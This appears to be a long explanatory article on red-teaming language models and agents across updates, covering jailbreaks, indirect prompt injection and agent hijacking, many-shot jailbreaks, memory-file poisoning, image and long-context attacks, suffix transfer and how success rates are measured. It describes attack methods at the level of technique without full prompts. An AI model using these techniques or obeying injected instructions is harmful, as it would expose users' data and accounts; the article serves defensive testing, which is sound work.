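# Red-teaming updated AI models: why old attacks stop working, why new ones appear, and how testing can keep up with releases

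## What a red-team result says about a model version

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to learn how someone could make it do harm. The name comes from military exercises, where a red team plays the enemy. The attackers may work for the company that makes the system, for a government institute or independently, and many now use one AI model to write attacks on another. They report examples of attacks that worked, and often the share of attempts that succeeded.

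Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text and, increasingly, takes actions on a computer. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Companies replace the weights or change other parts of the system every few weeks, so a test result can be out of date within weeks.

Some red-teaming looks for weaknesses without trying to measure them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe much of this work as a kind of existence proof, because one working attack shows that a weakness exists, however rarely the attack works. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that no weakness exists, and its strength depends on where and how long the team looked.

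### Attacks, and the safeguards they meet

Most attacks on language models are one of two kinds, which differ in whose intent they defeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as an attack in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer. The user might put a forbidden request inside a spy story, or translate it into a language that was rare in the training data. Most jailbreaks work for only a narrow range of requests, but a universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests without rewriting, which makes it far more useful to an attacker whose plan has several steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes this breadth as one of four factors in its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

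In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The target is usually an agent, meaning a model with tools that let it read email, browse the web or run programs on someone's behalf. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or message for the agent to read. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data. The model receives the developer's trusted instructions and a stranger's email in one input. In CAISI's tests, a hijacked agent might send a user's cloud files to an unknown address, or a phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day.

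An attack vector is the route an attack takes, such as a long prompt, an image or a page that an agent reads. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful output or action. Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model's weights by training the model on harmful requests until it reliably declines them. Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that check the request before the model answers it and the answer before the user sees it.

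Agents need further safeguards because their mistakes are actions. *Progent* and *CaMeL* restrict what an agent's tools may do, whatever text the agent has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls such defences action-level and proposes testing them against an attacker who knows the rules they enforce. If the limits hold, they block a forbidden payment even when an injected instruction has completely misled the model.

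Developers stack these layers. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists classifiers, safety training, access controls, and monitoring after the fact. An update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), written under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth and adds that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Stacking also makes failed attacks harder to interpret. Testers can't tell from the failure alone which layer stopped an attack, so they can't tell what would happen if that layer changed.

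### The model version and the deployed system

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights. A deployed system is that version plus its system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), filters, tools, any memory of earlier sessions, and access settings. Attackers interact only with deployed systems, and several systems can use the same model version.

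Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A difference as small as the system prompt can matter too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

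The widest spread of results for a single model version comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack on it failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

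A fix can also leave the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic dealt with some child-safety problems in its June 2026 models largely by editing the claude.ai system prompt. A developer who calls the same model without that prompt does not get that fix.

Testers therefore need to know exactly which version they tested, and the model's name is a poor guide. Companies freeze a version as a snapshot, traditionally with a date in its name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. They also offer aliases, which point to whichever snapshot the company currently prefers. The page for OpenAI's *Chat Latest* warns that the snapshot behind chat-latest "will be regularly updated", and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a new or changed snapshot on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. Two tests of chat-latest a month apart may well involve different models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called a similar,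 earlier alias risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

A model name without a date can refer to either an alias or a frozen snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same name format, is a frozen snapshot. The only snapshot listed for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also has no date. A name can also change which version it refers to. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began routing every request for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Someone who replayed August's attacks in mid-October using the same model name would have tested gemini-3.8-flash, possibly without noticing.

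The system around a model can change even when the model's weights are frozen. Anthropic says it may change components such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word) without changing the model's name. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images, and it also kept the same name. That small fix might matter more than a new release to anyone who had tested attacks hidden in images. To be usable, a test record therefore has to include the date and settings as well as the model's name.

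*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which found that newer versions do not reliably resist attacks better, sorts these changes by size, using a distinction from software engineering. An "upgrade" replaces one named version with another, even if only one dated snapshot with the next, while an "update" is a smaller improvement within a version. The two categories can overlap. On 16 February 2024, the alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from one dated snapshot to a later one. The paper treats that switch as an update, although the same change between the dated names would be an upgrade. An attacker has no reason to care about the difference, so "update" here means any change to the deployed system, from a new filter to a new generation of model.

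### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks or attempts that count as successful. The definition hides a choice of unit. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, published rates mostly count goals: a tester takes a list of harmful requests, tries each one some number of times, and scores a request as broken if any try worked. More tries then raise the rate with no improvement in the attack. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

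1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

When *p* is 1%, a single try almost always fails, but at least one of 90 tries succeeds about 60% of the time, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. CAISI saw the same effect in practice across five hijacking tasks, where its average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

A red-team result also depends on the judge, which is the person, simple program or AI model that decides what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each model, and scored the replies in several ways. One judge was a keyword search that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Another was an AI model instructed to score how specific and convincing the reply was. When the requests were translated into languages such as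 Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the keyword search counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while the AI judge counted four (2.7%).

At least part of the gap has a mundane explanation. When the researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The keyword search measures whether the model declined, but most readers of an attack success rate will assume it measures whether the model helped.

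The same ambiguity arises outside laboratories. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Nobody can settle such a dispute without an agreed criterion for what counts as a jailbreak.

The last distinction is between replayed and adaptive attacks. In a replay test, testers run attacks collected against an earlier version, unchanged, on a new one. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat. Researchers say that an attack transfers when it succeeds on a system other than the one it was developed against, so a replay test measures transfer from the old version to the new. In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops the attack against the system being tested and revises it based on how the system responds.

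Results from the two methods can differ greatly. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences against prompt injection, Spotlighting, which marks untrusted material to help the model distinguish it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that material. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted its attacks to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Most of the twelve defences in the study failed similarly. The attackers had large computing budgets because the study tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so the figures do not predict what a casual attacker would achieve. Other tests also found that new attacks succeeded more often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports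 defences against which fixed attacks had low success rates but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. In CAISI's test of an updated Claude model, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. A low score on a replay test is therefore good evidence that those particular attacks have stopped working, but poor evidence that the system is hard to attack.

### Four conditions on every result

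A red-team result applies to one system, one set of attacks, one level of effort and one criterion of success. Changing any of these can change the result, even if the model's weights stay the same.

In an invented example, a tester has 50 requests that a bank's customer-service assistant should refuse. She puts each request into an old jailbreak, sends it once, and asks a colleague to decide whether the reply gives usable help. Four replies do, so the attack success rate is 8%. The table shows what she might find if she changed one condition at a time, restoring each before changing the next.

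| Condition changed | What the tester does differently | Requests broken, of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Old jailbreak, one attempt, human judge | 4 | 8% |
| System | Switches off the output filter | 11 | 22% |
| Attacks | Sends a jailbreak developed against this assistant | 29 | 58% |
| Effort | Makes ten attempts at each request | 17 | 34% |
| Success criterion | Counts every reply without a refusal phrase | 21 | 42% |

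A tester can't work out how many requests will succeed at least once in ten attempts from the success rate for one attempt. Suppose she tests 50 requests, and the true average chance of success per attempt is 8%. If every request had an 8% chance on each attempt, about 57% of them would succeed at least once in ten attempts. If four requests always worked and the other 46 never did, the figure would still be 8%. Real systems lie somewhere between these two cases, and the tester has to make the ten attempts to find out where.

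The conditions are also hard to separate in practice. Developing a jailbreak against the bank's assistant takes many trial messages, so testing with new attacks usually also involves more effort. Nguyen and colleagues had this problem when they compared two methods on one model. A method that rewrites the request led one that nests it in layers of fiction by 32 percentage points. After they changed both the number of replies allowed and the way the rewriting search was organised, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points, and they could not say how much of the reversal came from each change.

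All five of the tester's figures cover only one type of harm, tried through typed text, and the table does not show this limit. Her coverage, the portion of possible attacks, harms and access routes that she tried, is small. If the assistant also reads uploaded documents, she has learned nothing about how it handles instructions hidden in them.

An update changes the system, so testers need to recheck every earlier result. An old jailbreak may no longer work, and a defence may have weakened, a change that testers call a safety regression. Testers also need to look for new attacks that no earlier test could have found, because these attacks exploit a tool, input type or ability that did not exist before.

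## List what changed and what each change exposes to attack

Release notes describe what users gain from an update, but the same changes may also help an attacker, so testers need a list of their own. For each part of the system that changed, they can list what input now reaches the model, who can supply it, which safeguards check it on the way, and what the model can do in response. If any of these answers is new, the old test suite probably has a gap there.

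*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) offers useful headings for listing changes to agents. A harness is the program around a model that sends it text, runs the tools it calls and determines which actions need a person's approval. Joshi lists six kinds of input that a harness should treat as untrusted: the model's own output, tool results and web pages, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is there. Testers can easily miss the last kind, such as a new scheduling feature that means the agent will sometimes read a stranger's text with no one watching. The list comes largely from one desktop program that Joshi built, so testers should expect to add headings.

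### Longer context and the many-shot jailbreak

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the typical window at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed how an attacker could exploit longer prompts. Language models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For example, after a few English sentences with French translations, a model will translate the next one. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker writes a long invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then puts the real request at the end.

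People already knew the short version of this attack, and models trained to refuse could withstand it. Anil and colleagues found that, on Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. A red team in early 2023 could hardly have discovered this, since fitting 256 examples in a 4,000-token window would leave fewer than 16 tokens for each question and its answer.

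The attack also grew stronger in a regular way. Let *P* be the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* examples. Averaged over many requests, the results fitted a power law:

average of −log *P* = *C* *n*^(−*α*) + *F*

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. *C* reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, *α* reflects how quickly added examples weaken that resistance, and *F* is a floor that the value can't fall below, however many examples are added. When *F* is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so a tester can measure a few short attacks and extrapolate to longer ones. The method can also detect a weakness while successes are still too rare to appear in sampled replies. However, it needs access to the model's probabilities, which the researchers lacked for Google's models, so they had to leave those models out.

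Refusal training, the obvious fix, worked less well than hoped because it raised *C* but left *α* almost unchanged, even when the training data included many-shot attacks. In the equation, when *F* is zero, the number of examples needed for a given chance of success is proportional to *C*^(1/*α*). If *α* were 0.5, doubling *C* would force the attacker to write four times as many examples. This would hinder the attacker until an update made the context window four times as long.

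Many-shot jailbreaking has weakened since 2024, at least in its original form. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law in 2025 on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a success rate of 63.5% on the same model and about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper's main results list 32 examples, but a later passage lists 64 for the 63.5% figure.) More examples still helped against resistant models. At 256 examples, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3.

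Chen and colleagues also examined how two small open models represent requests internally. With one harmful example in the prompt, the representation of a forbidden request was grouped with those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily away as the researchers added examples, and with 16 it was grouped with those of harmless requests. Placing a single example of a refusal after the request cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B to 4.2%.

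Many-shot attacks may work without harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, or meaningless filler. On the Llama 3.1 models, the harmless material and the filler weakened refusals at least as much as the harmful examples did. The instruction at the top of the prompt also had a large effect. With a safe instruction, the models mostly kept refusing until the context was nearly full. A filter that searches long prompts for harmful examples would find none in the filler.

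Agents fill their context windows in ordinary use, even without an attacker. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell well below its starting level of about 80%. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's drop is less alarming because by 200,000 tokens the agent could no longer complete harmless tasks either.

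A test suite written for a short context window doesn't cover long prompts. To cover them, the tester repeats her most important requests at several lengths up to the new maximum, padding the prompt at each length once with harmful examples and once with harmless filler. She also runs a harmless task at each length to check whether the model is refusing or has stopped working.

### From chat to agents

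In a plain chat, the model receives text only from the developer and the user, and a red team can test this by typing prompts. Once the model can open a web page or an inbox, people with no account and no connection to the user can also feed it text. Even an exhaustive set of typed jailbreaks would not test that route.

CAISI's hijacking tests are an example of a suitable test. They use AgentDojo, an open framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging service and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task that an attacker has hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. Old chat tests have no innocent user or third-party attacker, so pasting their prompts into an agent doesn't turn them into hijacking tests.

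Testers also need new malicious tasks when an agent gets new tools. When CAISI gave its agent a command line, it added a task in which the attacker tries to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address. An attacker could use this to start a conventional cyberattack on the user's computer. The framework had not covered this risk, and CAISI could often get the agent to do it.

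How a model responds to malicious requests from its user is a poor guide to how it handles attacks that arrive through material it reads. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested both kinds of attack on agents that use a web browser. Most models refused the direct requests. Gemini 3 Pro, the most susceptible model in both tests, complied with 35.3% of direct attacks and 62.2% of indirect ones.

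Counting refusals, as chat tests usually do, also stops being informative. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, an AI judge found that attackers had compromised 19.6% of the attacked runs on average, from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. No model refused more than 1.0% of the time, so most of the uncompromised runs involved no refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate came with a drop in completed user tasks, from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% under attack. That drop might satisfy an attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work. The new test has to record whether the agent finished the user's task as well as whether it did the attacker's.

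Some attacks on an agent bypass the model's judgement completely. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that operates a web browser. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on the mode that lets the assistant act without asking. Testing the model with prompts would not have exposed the flaw, because it was in ordinary code. An update that connects a model to a browser therefore needs a conventional security review as well as red-teaming, and the change list should record which actions still require approval.

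### Memory that lasts between sessions

An instruction hidden in a web page normally affects an agent only while the agent is working with that page. If the instruction gets into the agent's memory, it can affect the agent again in every later session. Coding agents such as Claude Code keep much of this memory in plain text files of preferences and project notes, and load some of these files automatically when a session starts.

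In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models each, in a workspace built for an invented software engineer. They rarely got an agent to overwrite its memory files by showing it malicious outside material. But when they put malicious instructions into the files themselves, the agents often treated those instructions as the user's own, in the current session and in later ones. Attack success varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal.

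How much this matters depends on how easily an attacker can get the first instruction into the files, which Gadgil and colleagues did not study. An attacker could plausibly plant it in the ready-made configuration files that people copy from public repositories, since anyone who copies a file adopts every line in it. Cisco researchers had earlier used a malicious software package to alter Claude Code's memory, but Anthropic then closed that route.

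AgentDojo's 629 security test cases each run within a single session, so they can't detect effects that carry over to the next. Gadgil and colleagues used a sequence of three tasks that can. The agent does one task with the planted instruction in memory, then an unrelated task during which it may tidy its notes, then a third task that gives the instruction another chance to take effect. Afterward, the tester checks what the agent did and whether the instruction is still in the memory file. She needs a separate test of whether an outsider can write to memory, since a system might pass one test and fail the other.

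### Images, audio and extended reasoning

A photograph of a forbidden request contains the same words as the typed version, but a text-only filter won't detect them. Testers therefore first need to find out which safeguards receive a new input type. For audio, a filter might get the sound, a transcript or nothing, and each leaves different gaps. The basic test to add puts requests that the system refuses as text into pictures or speech and checks whether it still refuses them.

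Attackers can also use older methods on the new input. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) analyses the many-example attack in models that take images as well as text. It treats safety training as an initial expectation of safe behaviour, and each harmful example as evidence against it. This evidence accumulates, though harmless examples offset it, and varied examples have more effect than near-duplicates because they overlap less. If this account is right, a test suite with one harmful picture per request will miss attacks that build up over a series of pictures.

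Extended reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, gives attackers a way to hide a harmful request. They can scatter pieces of it across a long document, then ask a neutral question that the model can answer only by combining them. A filter that checks only the question won't detect the harmful aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test of this kind for 15 models, with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. It compares how each model refuses when the request is stated openly and when the model has to infer it. A test suite of plainly worded requests covers only the first case.

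Reasoning may also make a model more resistant to attack. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models against an automated attack spread over several turns of conversation, using 100 harmful behaviours for each model. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was the most resistant. One model's result isn't enough to establish that reasoning was the cause, but it is a good reason to test both settings when an update lets users switch reasoning on or off.

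### New forms of access and new system prompts

Fine-tuning access lets customers continue a model's training on their own data, so they can alter the weights that produce refusals, deliberately or by accident. In the many-shot research, Chen and colleagues argue that a prompt full of harmful examples affects a model much as training on those examples would. A customer with fine-tuning access can train the model on the examples directly and then doesn't need to send them with every request.

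Tests of the model as the company ships it say little about customers' modified copies. The missing test is to fine-tune copies under controlled conditions, on harmless data as well as on data an attacker might choose, and repeat the refusal tests on each copy. (A company's own retraining can weaken refusals too.)

Smaller access features are easier to overlook. The basic many-shot attack requires an interface that accepts an invented conversation history. When Anil and colleagues wrote their paper, the API accepted one, but the ChatGPT and Claude.ai websites did not. If a company had tested only its website and then opened an API, it would have exposed the same model to an attack the company had never tested.

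Function calling lets a model produce structured instructions for other software. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) cites 2024 work in which harmful requests written as function specifications got past filters that worked in chat. For each new interface, testers should send a sample of the old requests through every field that accepts text.

A new system prompt needs the same scrutiny, because a few sentences can provide much of a model's defence. In one of Anil and colleagues' experiments, a 205-example attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding written warnings before and after the incoming prompt reduced that to 2%, while adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. Someone who later shortened the warnings to save space could undo most of the protection without changing the model.

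Other defences don't depend on the system prompt. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that recent models still resisted a set of known attacks when the researchers cut the system prompt to almost nothing. A tester can check whether a defence depends on the prompt by running the same attacks with the old system prompt, the new one and none.

### Greater capability

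Polyakov and Kuznetsov describe a family of attacks that hide harmful requests in ciphers, computer code or pictures made of keyboard characters. These attacks exploit the fact that safety training consists mostly of ordinary language, but they also need a model that can decode the request and follow it. An attack in Morse code, for example, fails if the model can't read Morse. When an update makes a model better at decoding, an attack that used to produce nonsense can therefore start to work, even if the model's safety training hasn't changed.

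Better in-context learning also makes a model better at learning from malicious prompts. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, which were better at learning from prompts, tended to need fewer examples before the many-shot attack succeeded.

A tester's old records may list an attack as a failure whether the previous version refused it or misunderstood it, but only a refusal is evidence of a defence. To check whether misunderstanding was the cause, she can first send both versions a harmless message in the same cipher or complicated format. If only the new version can follow it, she should treat every attack that failed in that format as untested.

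A newer model's greater capability, or its training, can also make it resistant to an attack that worked on older models. A 2024 study cited by Polyakov and Kuznetsov found that ten plain examples of harmful answers raised the attack success rate on Vicuna, an early open model, from 1% to 87%. When Polyakov and Kuznetsov tried a few plain examples on GPT-5.4, every attempt failed.

But in the same experiment, 58% of attempts succeeded when the researchers presented the same harmful content as an abstract exercise. On a standard set of harmful requests, a refined version with ten examples succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 0.0% for asking directly. The researchers suggest that the model's skill at completing patterns overrode its training to refuse. That may be right, but capability can't be the whole explanation, because resistance varied across the ten OpenAI models they surveyed.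 GPT-5, GPT-5.2 resisted completely while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 did not, and GPT-5.4-pro resisted where GPT-5.4 failed.

Progress is clearer for agents. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* collects published success rates, such as 98% for one attack on GPT-4o and 60% for another on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers rebuilt several well-known techniques by hand and tried them on 2026 models, none of the 40 attempts succeeded.

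That result doesn't prove immunity, because hand-made copies may be weaker than the originals and zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. Testers should therefore expect a more capable version to have different weaknesses, and test whether it has fewer.

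### A worked example: images and email

Suppose the bank in the earlier invented example updates its customer-service assistant. Customers can now send images in the chat, and the assistant can read and send email from the bank's service mailbox. The bank also adds a paragraph about handling email to the system prompt. The model's weights and the filters, which check typed requests and the assistant's chat replies, stay the same.

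The tester first checks which of her old results still apply. Her figure of four broken requests out of 50 came from typed chat, which still uses the same model and filters. But the system prompt has changed, so she replays a sample before relying on the figure. If the sample gives a similar result, the figure still holds, but only for typed chat.

Two of her other conclusions no longer hold. She had reported that the output filter kept account details out of the assistant's replies, but the filters weren't changed and none of them checks outgoing email. She had also rated every successful jailbreak as minor, because the worst outcome was an embarrassing paragraph on a customer's screen. The same jailbreak might now send an email from the bank's own address, so she has to rate its severity again.

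She then lists the missing tests and scores each from 1 to 3 for likely harm and for ease of attack. She multiplies the two scores to rank the tests roughly.

| Missing test | Harm | Ease | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A stranger's email instructs the assistant to forward customer records | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| An image attached to an email carries the same instruction | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| A customer persuades the assistant to email a scam to someone else | 2 | 2 | 4 |
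| A customer puts a forbidden request in an image in the chat | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A customer builds up to a forbidden request over many images | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stranger's email comes first because the attacker needs only the bank's public email address. Two recent reports support its high score for ease. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found real phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers got around the safeguards of Manus, a commercial agent. Neither report gives a success rate the bank could use, so the tester still has to measure her own.

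The second test is needed only because the two features arrived together. If one team tests images in the chat and another tests text in emails, both could approve the update without anyone testing an image sent by email. The ease score is lower because the attack works only if the assistant opens attachments.

The scores are judgements, and a low success rate in testing shouldn't push a severe attack down the list. CAISI makes this point about its own results. Its agent seldom managed to steal and delete a user's largest files, but that would be far worse than sending a harmless email to a stranger. The bank could make the first three attacks harder by requiring an employee to approve every outgoing message. The tester would then need to try those attacks with realistic messages and busy employees, because approval protects customers only if employees read the messages they approve.

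## Replay the old attacks and work out why they fail or succeed

Replaying old attacks is a sensible first test of an update, provided the same judge scores the replies by the same criterion as before. But an attack can stop working for several reasons, and only some of them make the system safer, so the tester needs to know why it failed as well as the score.

She should also send the attacks to the old version again, because some of the original successes may have been luck. Then she should send the new version the same requests without the jailbreaks. Models comply with some harmful requests anyway, and those shouldn't be counted as successes for the attack.

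### How well attacks carry over between models

Much of the early work on transfer compared different companies' models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, built a program that searches for suffixes, strings of odd-looking text that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search needs access to a model's weights, so they ran it on small open models and then tried the suffixes on commercial ones. By trying several suffixes per request, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with 86.6% of 388 harmful requests, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Claude 2 with 2.1%. Without a suffix, the models complied with 1.8%, 8.0% and 0.0%, respectively.

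Zou and colleagues warned that these rates, which seemed to show that newer models were safer, might be misleading. Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's replies, so the suffixes may have worked on GPT-3.5 because the two models were closely related. Claude's chat website also seemed to have a filter that its API lacked, so some of Claude's resistance may not have come from the model itself.

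In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tried the same search with 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the requests alone. The average rise was close to zero on six models whose developers had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Suffixes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

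Meade and colleagues could still reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, and they attributed the disagreement to their wider choice of models. Their published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title and calls the suffixes "not consistently transferable". Some of the confusion came from the word "universal", which Zou and colleagues used for a suffix that works on many requests, while the 2024 title referred to suffixes that work on many models. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes did carry over to new kinds of request on models that were easy to break.

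*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes two models similar enough to share weaknesses. The researchers used small models from 75 runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The runs covered 25 sets of training data, with three runs on each that differed only in their random seed. The researchers then made two versions of each model with the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, and sent all 150 versions 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

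Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same weaknesses. The correlation between their per-prompt non-refusal rates was 0.984. For models from separate runs on the same data it was 0.811, not much higher than the 0.779 for models from runs on different data. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

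A company can therefore change which jailbreaks work best just by pretraining again, without making the model safer. A new run reshuffled the weaknesses more than it removed them. The prompts that broke one model most often still broke a model from another run on the same data about 93% as often. A tester should find out whether an update started from a new base model. If it did, she should expect some old attacks to fail and treat those failures as weak evidence of better safety. The exact percentages won't carry over to commercial systems, because these models had at most a billion parameters and a real update usually changes the safety training as well.

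The type of attack matters too. Ordinary wording may carry over between models better than a string that a search has fitted to one model's weights. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes a method that picks the best from a set of jailbreaks, and reports that jailbreaks chosen on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model succeeded about 82% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter one.

### Why an old attack fails

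An old attack may fail because the developer dealt with it specifically, by training the new version on it or adding a filter that recognises it. This is most likely when the attack is public. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports tests of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run after the findings were disclosed to developers. Four older attacks all scored 0%, but for two of them OpenAI's filters blocked the long prompts before they reached the model, so those two results are evidence only about the filters. The paper's own attack still worked sometimes, though much less often than on the models tested in May.

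An old attack may also fail because it depended on details of the old version. If the new version has a different tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, the same suffix reaches the model as a different sequence. Changes to the hidden markers that separate the user's text from the model's can spoil an attack that imitates a conversation. Even small changes to the weights can stop an attack from working. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) found only partial transfer of optimised images, and only between near-identical models or between saved stages of one model's training. The new version may still be just as vulnerable to an attack developed against it.

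The update may have made the model more robust in general, so that it refuses harmful requests even when they are disguised in ways it didn't see in training. The developer hopes for this result, but a replay test can't establish it.

The model may also go along with the attack but produce nothing useful to the attacker. It might discuss the subject in general terms, write a harmless story or misread a request in code. A keyword search for refusals, like the one Nguyen and colleagues tried, would count all of these as successful attacks.

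### Checks that separate the reasons

The tester should first read a sample of the replies and any error messages, which is usually enough to identify harmless answers and blocked prompts. She can then reword the attacks that the model refused, keeping the same approach. If the reworded attacks work, the developer's fix probably covers only the original wording and not the underlying weakness. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation, although the researchers did not measure how often. Replaying the original prompts unchanged would miss every attack that needed adaptation.

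If a program produced an attack, she can also run that program again on the new version. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes code that reproduces 30 published attacks. Twenty of them succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models tested. A stored prompt can fail while the method behind it still works, so a good archive includes the method.

A developer can leave whole families of attack, such as ciphers or role play, out of the safety training data. If the finished model resists the families it was trained on but not the others, it has learned to resist only particular attacks. An outside tester rarely knows what the training data contained, so the closest she can come to this test is to use private attacks that nobody has published or sent to the company's API. Each attack stops being secret once she uses it.

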